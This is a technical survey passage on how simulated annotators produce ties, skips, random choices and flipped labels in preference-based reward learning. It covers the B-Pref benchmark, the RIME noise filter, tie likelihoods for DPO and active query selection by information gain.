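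A tie between indistinguishable clips gives the learner almost no information, because the clips' features are nearly the same and any set of weights would predict a tie. If an interface uses the same button for "equally good" and "I can't tell the difference", it mixes very informative answers with nearly useless ones. The learner can separate them only by checking how much the features differ, which requires features that capture what people see.

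Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use ties to learn which features don't matter. When the stove is off, for example, a simulated user rates two states as equally good at respecting the distance from the stove, however close the robot is. This answer teaches the learner to ignore distance when there is no heat. The team considers such answers important enough to give ties their own adjustable weight in the loss function.

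Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users who could answer "about equal", then compared a learner that used these ties with one that discarded them. Using the ties improved learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, but made very little difference in a more abstract control task. The learner interpreted ties with the same formula that generated them, so the experiment shows the most that ties can contribute under this model.

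### Half labels, tie likelihoods and discarded queries

A learner can handle a tie in three ways. It can store the label (0.5, 0.5) and use the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It can use a tie likelihood, changing the reward model to make the tie more probable under a formula such as Rao and Kupper's. Or it can discard the query.

Many deep learning studies use the half label. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, for instance, keep it among the possible answers while directing their method at flipped labels. Suppose the reward model predicts a gap of $d$ between two clips that the annotator calls equal. The half label and the tie likelihood both push the predicted gap towards zero, but with different strengths:

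$$\text{half label: } \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{Rao–Kupper: } \sigma(\delta + d) - \sigma(\delta - d),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The table uses $\delta = 1$ for Rao and Kupper's model and $\nu = 0.86$ for Davidson's.

| Predicted gap | Half label | Rao–Kupper likelihood | Davidson likelihood | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0 |
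| 3 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0 |

A tie contradicts a predicted gap of 3 most strongly under Rao and Kupper's model, where large gaps rarely produce ties. When a tie is instead labeled one half, the gradient with respect to the predicted gap never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude.

The Rao–Kupper likelihood also changes how an ordinary choice affects the learned reward. If the annotator could have declared a tie and didn't, the gap is probably not tiny. At a predicted gap of 1, a label that confirms the prediction widens the predicted gap with a strength of 0.5, compared with 0.27 under plain Bradley–Terry.

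Half labels also give the learner some information about the size of rewards when a hard threshold determines the ties. Error-free choices alone put no limit on the size of the learned rewards, but a tie label does, because doubling the rewards also doubles any predicted gap between tied clips, which raises the loss.

But the half label treats "too close to call" as "exactly equal", which leads to contradictions. Suppose three clips score 30, 32 and 34 and the threshold is 3. The annotator calls 30 and 32 a tie, and 32 and 34 a tie, yet it prefers 34 to 30. No set of rewards can make both neighbouring pairs exactly equal and still rank the last clip above the first. If these are the only labels, the loss is lowest when the rewards of neighbouring clips differ by about 0.76. This gives the correct order, but the reward model can never fit all three labels well. A model with a threshold could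 fit all three, since each tie would then mean only that the gap is less than 3.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, half labels did no obvious harm. Agents did better with the annotator that declares ties than with the error-free one on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Information about the size of rewards may be part of the reason, but not all of it, because the annotator that skips queries also outperformed the error-free one, and a skipped query provides no such information.

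### The bias from ignoring ties

Many preference datasets offer no tie option, so people have to name a winner even when they see no difference. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if people really follow Rao and Kupper's model and, when forced to choose, toss a coin for every tie. A Bradley–Terry learner with unlimited data then finds the gap $\hat\Delta$ that satisfies

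$$\sigma(\hat\Delta) = P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}).$$

Half labels lead to the same result, because the label (0.5, 0.5) is the average of the two outcomes of the coin toss. They merely avoid the extra randomness. Solving for the learned gap gives

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so the learner underestimates every gap. The error never exceeds $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.43 when $\delta = 1$.

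Discarding ties has the opposite effect. The remaining choices come mostly from occasions when the annotator perceived a large gap, so a plain Bradley–Terry learner overestimates the true gap. But under Davidson's model, discarding ties causes no bias, because the remaining choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The next table shows the gap a plain Bradley–Terry learner would estimate with unlimited data, for $\delta = 1$ and $\nu = 0.86$.

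| True gap | Rao–Kupper annotator, half labels | Rao–Kupper annotator, ties discarded | Davidson annotator, half labels | Davidson annotator, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.43 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.74 | 1.07 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 4.57 | 5.98 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

A learner that uses the annotator's tie formula with the right parameter recovers the true gap in every row. The best way to handle ties therefore depends on how the annotator produces them. If an experimenter simulates ties with one formula and has the learner discard them, discarding may work well or badly only because of that formula.

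None of these errors reverses a preference, since a larger true gap always leads to a larger learned one. In control tasks the damage is often small, because over small gaps the bias mostly shrinks all rewards by the same factor, which does not change the best policy. The bias matters more when training language models, where a typical method weighs the learned reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the learned gaps are too small, the penalty has too much influence.

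Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a random hidden reward with labels from Rao and Kupper's model. A learner with the matching tie likelihood estimated reward gaps more accurately than a Bradley–Terry learner that received a random winner for each tie. Its average error was smaller by 0.02 at $\theta = 2$ and by 0.04 at $\theta = 10$. These gains are modest, given that the formula allows a bias of up to 1.6 at $\theta = 10$.

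### Experiments with tied answers from language models

Chen and colleagues tested tie likelihoods on machine translation and summarisation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. An answer's implicit reward depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of the Llama 3 models discarded pairs of similar answers before applying DPO.

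For translation, the team had a language model produce 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions became a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores became a tied pair. Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, so it treated the slightly higher-scoring version in each tied pair as the winner. Adding these tied pairs made the translations worse. When the team replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's, the translations were about as good as with clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the original one.

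When the model was trained only on clear pairs, its implicit reward gaps on new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13, so it strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations, in no consistent direction. With Rao and Kupper's likelihood, which allows training on ties as well, the standard deviation was 1.3. At the setting that worked best, the model correctly classified 72 per cent of tied pairs as ties, up from 33 per cent, but its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87 to 75 per cent.

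These ties came from a quality measure rather than from people. Liu and colleagues also had no ties labelled by people, so they asked two language models, Llama and Qwen, whether the two answers were equally good in each of the more than 160,000 pairs in an existing dialogue dataset. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 3,553, or roughly 0.5 and 2 per cent of the pairs.

Liu and colleagues then trained with $\theta = 5$, which had given the highest accuracy in an earlier test on the same dialogues. That value implies far more ties than either model found. Earlier reward models had estimated a gap between −0.6 and 2.94 for about 84 per cent of the pairs. Across this range, Rao and Kupper's formula with $\theta = 5$ predicts a tie at least 9 per cent of the time, even with the estimates corrected for the bias from ignoring ties. A value of $\theta$ that helps the learner may therefore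 be unrealistic for a simulated annotator.

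## A complete simulated annotator and what learners do with its labels

Lee and colleagues' annotator for the B-Pref benchmark can combine skips, ties, random choices and flips. It applies them in that order, and the order determines which labels can be wrong.

Suppose both thresholds are 3, the rationality coefficient is 1, the flip rate is 0.1 and there is no recency weighting.

| Clip scores | Answer | Chance of a wrong choice |
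|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2.5 | skipped | – |
| 1 and 3.5 | tie | none |
| 31 and 33 | tie | none |
| 1 and 4.5 | choice | 12% |
| 20 and 30 | choice | 10% |

The program never flips a tie, because the flip comes last and applies only to choices. If a third of the labels are ties, a flip rate of 10 per cent reverses only 6.7 per cent of all labels. A person whose finger slips could just as easily hit the "equal" button, or miss it when they meant to press it.

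The tie test also removes the close pairs on which the logistic formula would make most of its errors. With these settings, the formula picks the wrong clip at most 4.7 per cent of the time, so most wrong labels come from flips. The combined annotator therefore makes no mistakes on the closest pairs but mislabels about one in ten obvious pairs, which is the opposite of the pattern the logistic formula was meant to imitate.

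The skip test ignores the recency weight, just as the tie test does. Suppose the robot in one clip stands still for 48 steps and runs for the last two, earning 1 per running step, while the robot in the other clip never moves. The better clip scores only 2, so the annotator skips the query, although an annotator who mainly remembers the end would have a clear preference.

### The six standard annotators

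Lee and colleagues change one setting of the error-free annotator at a time, which isolates the effect of each distortion.

| Annotator | Name in B-Pref | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | Oracle | nothing |
| Random choice | Stoc | rationality coefficient of 1 |
| Flips | Mistake | flip rate of 0.1 |
| Skips | Skip | skip threshold that grows with the agent's return |
| Ties | Equal | tie threshold that grows with the agent's return |
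| Recency | Myopic | recency weight of 0.9 |

The appendix lists a flip rate of zero for the flipping annotator, which must be a misprint, since that would make it identical to the error-free annotator. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that possibly none of the six annotators matches a real person, and suggest that other researchers combine the settings.

### What the 2021 experiment found

Lee and colleagues tested two learners on four tasks. In two, a simulated robot with two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped) learns to walk. In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps a ball into a hole. The learners received up to 2,000 labels on the walking tasks and up to 20,000 on the arm tasks.

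PrefPPO is a modernised version of Christiano and colleagues' method. It trains the policy only on recent behaviour, so outdated rewards do little damage, but each round needs new experience. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel published earlier in 2021, keeps all past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. In the benchmark, both learners first explored without labels, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This gives the annotator more varied clips to compare than random movement would.

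Each learner trained ten times with each annotator. Lee and colleagues dropped the best and worst quarter of the runs and averaged the rest, so that a few lucky or failed runs would not skew the average. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, and by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks. Both learners did fairly well when every choice was correct, but often did badly with the random-choice and flipping annotators.

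Lee and colleagues use only charts to show the advantage of ties and skips over error-free labels on Quadruped, the harder walking task. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 and printed the numbers. The table gives PEBBLE's averages over five runs, as returns for the walking tasks and success rates for the robot-arm tasks.

| Task | Error-free | Ties | Skips | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
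| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Button press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

The effects of ties and skips are in the same direction as in 2021, but five runs are too few to be sure of them. On Quadruped, the standard deviation between runs with error-free labels was 194, so the 123-point advantage for ties is only about 1.2 standard errors. MRN, another learner in the comparison, scored 683 with error-free labels, 667 with ties and 653 with skips. RIME, the learner that Cheng and colleagues proposed, gained 106 points from ties, and its runs varied much less, so that gain is harder to attribute to chance. Ties and skips probably help some learners on some tasks.

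One possible reason is that an error-free annotator ranks every pair, however small the difference. With only 2,000 labels, the reward model may learn to predict a tiny difference in score from some irrelevant detail of the clips. If the annotator declares a tie or skips the pair, the model isn't trained to predict a difference.

Recency weighting hurt PEBBLE only on Walker, where results varied widely between runs. The learner weights every step in a clip equally, while this annotator gives later steps more weight. But the program cuts clips at many different points, so the same movement appears near the end of some clips and near the beginning of others. The reward model has to give that movement the same reward in every clip, which probably evens out much of the distortion.

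### Why label smoothing did not help

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy for wrong labels. It replaces the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05), so training doesn't push the reward model toward complete certainty. The gains were marginal on Walker with the flipping annotator.

This is because smoothing hardly weakens the effect of a wrong label on the reward model. The table shows how strong that effect is when the model scores clip A 5 higher than clip B but a flipped label favours B.

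| Learner | Push from the wrong label |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.94 |
| Allowance for random answers | 0.11 |

The last row is the 2017 formula of Christiano and colleagues. Lee and colleagues describe smoothing as following that work. Both methods use 10 per cent, but smoothing changes the label, while the allowance changes the predicted probability.

Cheng and colleagues confirmed that smoothing has little effect. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, PEBBLE averaged 431 on Walker without smoothing and 425 with it.

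### More efficient learners and more fragile ones

Most learners that followed PEBBLE were designed to need fewer labels. SURF, for example, adds artificial labels for pairs on which the reward model is already confident, and RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the reward models' predictions differ. Cheng and colleagues tested these learners with annotators that flip labels at five rates. On Walker, PEBBLE averaged 692 across the five rates, RUNE 584, MRN 537 and SURF 211. Getting more out of each label also increases the effect of wrong labels, so tests with error-free annotators can make a fragile method look like an improvement.

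### RIME step by step

RIME is PEBBLE with a filter for suspicious labels. The filter uses each label's loss, $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the reward model gives to the annotator's answer. The loss is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows as $p$ falls.

1. During the initial exploration, RIME trains the reward model to predict the reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues call this a warm start.
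2. After each batch of queries, it calculates the loss of every label collected so far.
3. It trusts the labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
4. It reverses the labels whose loss is above an upper threshold of 6.9. The reward model gives these answers a probability below one in a thousand.
5. It leaves out the labels in between, though it may trust them later, when the reward model has changed.
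6. It refits the reward model to the trusted and reversed labels and recalculates the rewards of past experience.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. The reward model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so it gives each wrong answer at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. The loss of a flipped label is therefore at least

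$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If correct labels have losses of at most $\rho = 0.1$, flipped labels have losses of at least 2.35, so the two groups are easy to separate. The two limits meet at $\rho = 0.69$, where the reward model may give both answers a probability of one half. Above that value, a flipped label can have a smaller loss than a correct one. The argument therefore works only for obvious pairs, because even a perfect reward model gives both answers similar probabilities when a pair is close.

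RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update. It also includes a margin of one to three times the standard deviation of the losses, and this multiple shrinks during training. It adds the margin because the agent keeps producing new kinds of behaviour, and the first correct labels for them will look surprising.

With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on the button task. A threshold of 0.71 admits a label only if the reward model gives it a probability of at least 49 per cent. At that threshold, RIME was learning almost entirely from labels that matched its reward model's predictions. This works if the model is mostly right, but a model that starts out wrong could reject the labels that would correct it.

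The warm start reduces this risk, although the reward for unfamiliar states contains no information about the task. Cheng and colleagues found that agents forget much of what they learned during exploration when a new, untrained reward model takes over, and the warm start makes the change less abrupt. On Walker with 30 per cent of labels flipped, removing the warm start cut RIME's return from 741 to 457. Removing the lower threshold cut it to 492, and removing the label reversal cut it to 693.

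### How much RIME helps

The next table compares PEBBLE and RIME with the same number of labels, again averaged over five runs. Each cell gives PEBBLE's number first and RIME's second.

| Task | Labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 500 | 749 / 909 | 490 / 806 | 230 / 493 |
| Quadruped (return) | 2,000 | 292 / 484 | 171 / 400 | 125 / 117 |
| Button press (success, %) | 10,000 | 93 / 100 | 22 / 92 | 18 / 39 |
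| Hammer (success, %) | 20,000 | 37 / 47 | 20 / 41 | 16 / 2 |

RIME helps most at a flip rate of 20 per cent, where it raises success on the button task from 22 to 92 per cent. At 30 per cent it has no advantage on Quadruped or Hammer. With twice as many labels, RIME reaches 301 on Quadruped and PEBBLE reaches 165. On Cheetah, a running task, the two methods did equally well when Cheng and colleagues averaged over all five flip rates.

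A rough calculation shows why high flip rates require so many more labels. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of wrong ones by $1-2\varepsilon$. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed for the same confidence grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Compared with a flip rate of 10 per cent, a rate of 30 per cent requires 4 times as many labels and 45 per cent requires 64 times as many.

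Cheng and colleagues' tests at extreme flip rates fit this pattern. On Walker with 45 per cent of labels flipped, RIME scored 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. At 50 per cent, where the labels are random, it scored 217 with 10,000 labels, so the score of 313 is only slightly better than learning from random labels.

Simpler filters can come close to RIME. One that drops the labels with the largest losses scored 295 on Quadruped with 30 per cent of labels flipped, against 301 for RIME, and succeeded 74 per cent of the time on the button task, against 80 per cent. But Cheng and colleagues let this filter drop up to 30 per cent of the labels, exactly the share they had flipped, and an experimenter with human annotators would not know what share of the labels was wrong.

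### Errors that are not random

All these tests flip labels regardless of what the clips show. If an annotator instead consistently marks down robots that look clumsy, even when they score well, a reward model can learn this as easily as any other preference. The labels then soon have small losses, so RIME's filter keeps them. It might even treat a few correct labels that contradict the pattern as errors.

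A small test suggests that people's errors differ from random flips. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to train a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of the students' answers disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from just 100 answers. With random flips at that rate, RIME had struggled on Walker and Cheetah with 1,000 answers. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the students probably disagreed with the hand-written reward mostly on close pairs, or in consistent ways that still described a backflip.

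Other methods make the learner less dependent on labels. Cao and colleagues start from a rough reward, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the object, and use preferences only to learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a).$$

The rough reward $r_0$ can come from a programmer, a language model or recorded demonstrations. The correction $r'$ lies between −1 and 1, and the program rescales $r_0$ to a comparable size. Wrong labels can therefore shift the reward only by a limited amount at each step. With an error-free annotator, this method learned faster than PEBBLE on eight tasks, including all four from B-Pref. Cao and colleagues also report that the rough reward keeps learning stable when labels are noisy. However, the same limit means that correct labels may be unable to fix a rough reward that is badly wrong.

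### How later studies reuse the annotator

B-Pref's distortions have become a standard test of robustness, even in studies on other topics. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, train a shared set of policies for up to 100 simulated users, who want a robot to move at different speeds. Some users' reward models are hard to optimise from scratch, so the method starts from policies already trained on other users' reward models. Each user receives the policy that scores highest under their own reward model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort 30 simulated users into a few groups and train one policy per group. Their users judge single clips as good or bad, so the team had to rewrite every distortion to apply to one clip.

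| Distortion | Lee and colleagues | Kim and Choi | Kim and colleagues, mild / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | coefficient 1 | coefficient 12 | coefficient 1 / 0.5 |
| Recency weight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.85 |
| Flip rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Skip | both clips score under a tenth of the agent's current average | both clips score under a tenth of the average in a fixed pool | random 10% / 25% of labels |
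| Tie | gap under a tenth of the agent's current average | gap under a tenth of the average in a fixed pool | score within 0.1 / 0.2 of the cut-off |
| Combination | one at a time | all five on every query | one at random for each label |

Kim and Choi apply the recency weight first, so their skip and tie tests use the weighted score. This removes the inconsistency in B-Pref's order. Their thresholds also stay fixed during training because they depend on a pool of recorded clips instead of the agent's current return.

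With all five distortions on, most of the wrong labels still come from flips. If a user's average clip scores 3, the tie threshold is 0.3. When two clips' scores differ by that much, an annotator with a coefficient of 12 picks the wrong one less than 3 per cent of the time, and less often at larger gaps. Flips then reverse 10 per cent of all choices.

The noise had no consistent effect on Kim and Choi's method. In eight comparisons between noisy and error-free labels, users' satisfaction with their policies was higher with noisy labels in four and lower in four. This doesn't show that the method tolerates wrong labels, because Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it predicted at least 90 per cent of error-free labels correctly. The noisy labels could therefore change a reward model's details but not make it inaccurate. With real users, there would be no error-free labels to check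 against.

Kim and colleagues' simulated user gives each clip a score between 0 and 1 and calls it good if the score is above 0.5. For the random-choice distortion, they put the distance from this cut-off into the logistic formula:

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(S-0.5)}}.$$

With a coefficient of 1, the user calls a perfect clip good only 62 per cent of the time and calls the worst possible clip good 38 per cent of the time. The same coefficient made B-Pref's annotator fairly reliable, because the clips in B-Pref differ by many points instead of a fraction of a point.

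Overall, the mild noise alters 16 per cent of the labels and the strong noise 28 per cent. Each distortion applies to a fifth of the labels, so under mild noise the near-random choices account for 8 to 10 of the 16 percentage points and the flips for only 2. Readers can therefore infer little about how the labels went wrong from a single figure for the noise level.

Their skip rule also differs from B-Pref's. B-Pref's annotator skips pairs in which both clips are poor, while theirs drops labels at random, which makes the dataset smaller without biasing it.

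Kim and colleagues limit the effect of noise in two ways. They train the part of the network that represents states and actions without preference labels, by having it predict what happens next, so wrong labels cannot distort it. They also pool the labels of similar users, each of whom gives only 50 or 100 labels. With three or five groups, the policies worked better for users than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user, and this mostly held at both noise levels.

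### When a wrong model of the annotator matters

Lee and colleagues warn that assuming a plain Bradley–Terry annotator, as their learners do, may lead to poor estimates. They cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that treating irrational people as merely noisy can badly distort the inferred reward. When the learner had a correct model of the person, some kinds of irrationality made the reward easier to infer.

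The damage depends on the kind of mistake in the learner's model. Suppose the annotator has a rationality coefficient of 2 and the learner assumes 1. With enough labels, every learned difference in reward is twice as large as the true one, but the best policy stays the same.

Overlooking a small flip rate can be worse. The table shows the gap a plain Bradley–Terry learner infers from unlimited answers to one query when the annotator has a coefficient of 1 and sometimes flips its choice.

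| True gap | No flips | 1% flipped | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.82 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 4.59 | 2.20 |

Small gaps hardly change, but large ones shrink a lot. If the annotator's probability of choosing A differs from the assumed one by a small amount $\Delta p$, the inferred gap changes by about

$$\frac{\Delta p}{p\,(1-p)}.$$

This is four times $\Delta p$ when the annotator is undecided and about a hundred times $\Delta p$ when it chooses A 99 per cent of the time. The learner can tell a large gap from a very large one only by how rarely the annotator picks the worse clip, so even a few slips hide the difference.

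Such an error can change which behaviour the learned reward ranks highest. Suppose a driver loses 10 points for a crash and earns 1 for each unit of speed. Some queries compare clips that differ only by a crash, and others compare clips that differ only by one unit of speed. With 1 per cent of answers flipped, the learner infers a penalty of 4.59 for a crash and a reward of 0.98 for a unit of speed. Driving six units faster and crashing then has an inferred total of about 1.3, although its true total is −4.

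None of the preferences learned in this example is reversed, so testing on similar pairs would not reveal the problem, but comparing a fast drive that ends in a crash with a slower, safe one would. The annotator would prefer the safe drive about 97 per cent of the time, which would contradict the learned rewards and push them towards the right order. Learners that collect labels throughout training often get such comparisons, because the agent starts crashing and its crashes appear in new clips.

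A learner that includes the correct flip rate in its formula recovers all the gaps in the table. Assuming too many flips causes the opposite error, making the learner overestimate the gaps. Suppose the learner assumes that 5 per cent of answers are flipped, but the annotator never flips any. At a gap of 3, the annotator picks the better clip 95.3 per cent of the time. The learner's formula cannot exceed 95 per cent, so the learner keeps increasing its estimate of the gap without ever fitting the answers.

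In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied the question more generally, for rewards inferred from people's behaviour. They proved that tiny, deliberately constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under additional assumptions, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model reliably improves the reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how far a person can depart from each standard model before the learner draws wrong conclusions about the reward.

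Errors in the reward also add up over time. Cheng and colleagues proved that if the learned reward is wrong by at most $\delta$ per step on average, the estimated value of a policy is wrong by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is $100\delta$.

The size of this error does not determine how much harm it does. If the learned reward is too high by the same amount at every step, the error in the value reaches the limit, but the best policy in fixed-length episodes stays the same. If the learned reward is wrong only in a few states that the current policy rarely visits, the average error is tiny, but training will steer the agent towards those states if the learned reward there is too high.

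## How the annotator model decides which questions are asked

In active querying, the learner uses its model of the annotator to predict the answer to each possible query, then asks the query it expects to learn the most from. If that model is wrong, the learner can ask the wrong questions as well as misread the answers.

For a linear reward, the method of Bıyık and colleagues works as follows.

1. The program keeps about 100 candidate weight lists that fit the answers so far.
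2. For each possible query, it puts every candidate's scores into the choice formula, which gives one predicted probability of answer A per candidate.
3. It combines these predictions into a single measure of how useful the answer would be, and asks the query with the highest value.
4. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gave to the actual answer, then draws a new set of candidates.

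The program plans only one query at a time because finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general. Methods differ mainly in the measure they use in step 3.

### Why volume removal favours identical clips

The 2017 method of Sadigh and colleagues tries to rule out as many candidates as possible with each answer, using a measure called volume removal. The candidates' probabilities add up to 1 before the update in step 4, which lowers the total. The volume removed is the size of this drop, measured before the program rescales the total to 1.

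Let $\bar p$ be the average predicted probability of answer A. Answer A reduces the total to $\bar p$, so it removes $1-\bar p$, and answer B removes $\bar p$. The expected volume removed is

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\bar p\,(1-\bar p).$$

This score reaches its maximum of one half when $\bar p$ is one half. If the two clips are identical, every candidate predicts a 50 per cent chance of A, so $\bar p$ is one half and the query gets the maximum score. But either answer halves every candidate's probability, so after rescaling the candidates are exactly as probable as before, and the program has learned nothing.

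Bıyık and colleagues proved this for queries with any number of clips. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query usually ends at a local optimum, which may be more informative than a pair of identical clips.

Pairs of almost identical options are also a problem. Suppose a robot is learning what speed a person prefers it to move at, and it treats every speed from 0 to 10 m/s as equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the person can't see the difference.

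### Subtracting the annotator's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. For a query with two clips, let $p_w$ be the probability of answer A under candidate $w$. Then

$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar p) - \text{average of } H(p_w), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $H$ is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for an answer that is certain. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the person's weights, which comes from the person's own difficulty in choosing.

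The table compares four queries for an annotator with a rationality coefficient of 1. Half of the candidates make the first prediction and the other half make the second.

| Query | Predicted chance of A | Volume removed | Program's uncertainty | Annotator's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gap of 0.1 either way | 52.5% / 47.5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
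| Gap of 3 either way | 95.3% / 4.7% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Gap of 3 in favour of A | 95.3% / 95.3% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Volume removal rates the first three queries equally, although only the third is worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues make the same comparison between a query whose answers are equally likely under every candidate and one whose answer is almost certain under each candidate but differs between candidates. The information gain for the second is close to one bit. The last query in the table is easy to answer but useless, because its likely answer is already known.

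Information gain favours easy questions only if the annotator model makes errors more likely when the two clips have similar rewards. In the running example, with two equally likely weight lists, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), clip A's reward is 0.1 higher under the first list and clip B's is 0.1 higher under the second. The expected gain from comparing them is 0.002 bits if the program assumes a rationality coefficient of 1, 0.16 bits if it assumes 10, and a full bit if it assumes an error-free annotator. With that last assumption, information gain gives the program no reason to avoid asking about 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. The same is true if the program assumes a fixed error probability, because the annotator's uncertainty is then the same for every pair.

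The annotator model can also determine when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a penalty, such as for the time it takes the person to answer, and stop when no query's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that this rule is optimal, because earlier answers on average only reduce the information that later ones can add. The program calculates the expected gain from the choice formula, so if the person makes more mistakes than the formula predicts, the program overestimates the gain and keeps asking for too long.

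### The 2019 simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two measures on driving, tossing, reaching with a robot arm and an abstract control problem. For each task, they simulated 100 users with random weights and let the program choose from 500,000 pairs of clips built from random actions. Information gain aligned the learned weights with the true ones faster in all four tasks, with and without an "about equal" option.

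The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, and slightly fewer than with random questions. The difference was greatest early in learning. In every task except reaching, when the team searched over all possible actions instead of the fixed list of pairs, learning was still faster with information gain.

The "about equal" option helped volume removal because identical clips no longer get the highest possible score, but they still score well. In these simulations, a pair of identical clips has a 46 per cent chance of a tie, which gives an expected volume removed of 0.64 out of a maximum of 0.67. The pair with a gap of 3 either way scores 0.59, so volume removal would still rank it below a pair of identical clips.

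The user studies tested whether people also find the questions easier, with 15 participants for driving and tossing and 12 for the robot arm. Participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in each task, 15 chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each question.

| Outcome | Driving | Tossing | Robot arm |
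|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, rated from 1 to 7 | higher with information gain | higher with information gain | higher with information gain |
| Pairs people could not tell apart | significantly fewer with information gain | significantly fewer with information gain | no significant difference reported |
| Preferred final behaviour | information gain | information gain | not tested |

For the last comparison, participants watched two clips, each optimised for the reward learned by one of the methods. The team left out the robot arm because computing its best movements would have taken too long.

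The ease ratings don't come from the choice formula, so they independently support its assumption that people find it hard to choose between clips with similar scores. The preference for the final behaviour also suggests that easier questions led to a better reward function. But the studies compared information gain only with volume removal, so they don't show how many fewer questions it would need than random selection. Participants also had no "about equal" button, so the evidence that this option speeds up learning comes only from simulated users.

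### More ties and better walking

The B-Pref experiments seem to show the opposite. Lee and colleagues tested several ways of choosing queries for PEBBLE on the Quadruped walking task. Each method except random choice started from a random batch of pairs.

- **Disagreement** selects the pairs on which three reward models' predictions vary most.
- **Entropy** selects the pairs for which one reward model's prediction is closest to 50 per cent.
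- **Coverage** selects pairs that differ from one another as much as possible, whatever the reward model predicts.

Lee and colleagues also combined coverage with disagreement and with entropy. Disagreement and entropy gave the best returns, while coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With the annotator that declares ties and a budget of 2,000 queries, disagreement and entropy produced a larger share of ties than the other methods, but the agents trained with them achieved higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries are especially informative for the reward model.

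This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, partly because "uncertainty" means different things in the two studies. Entropy is only the first term of information gain, so it gives identical clips the highest score, as volume removal does. Disagreement behaves more like information gain. It is zero if three reward models all predict 50 per cent, but high if they predict 10, 50 and 90 per cent, although the average is 50 in both cases.

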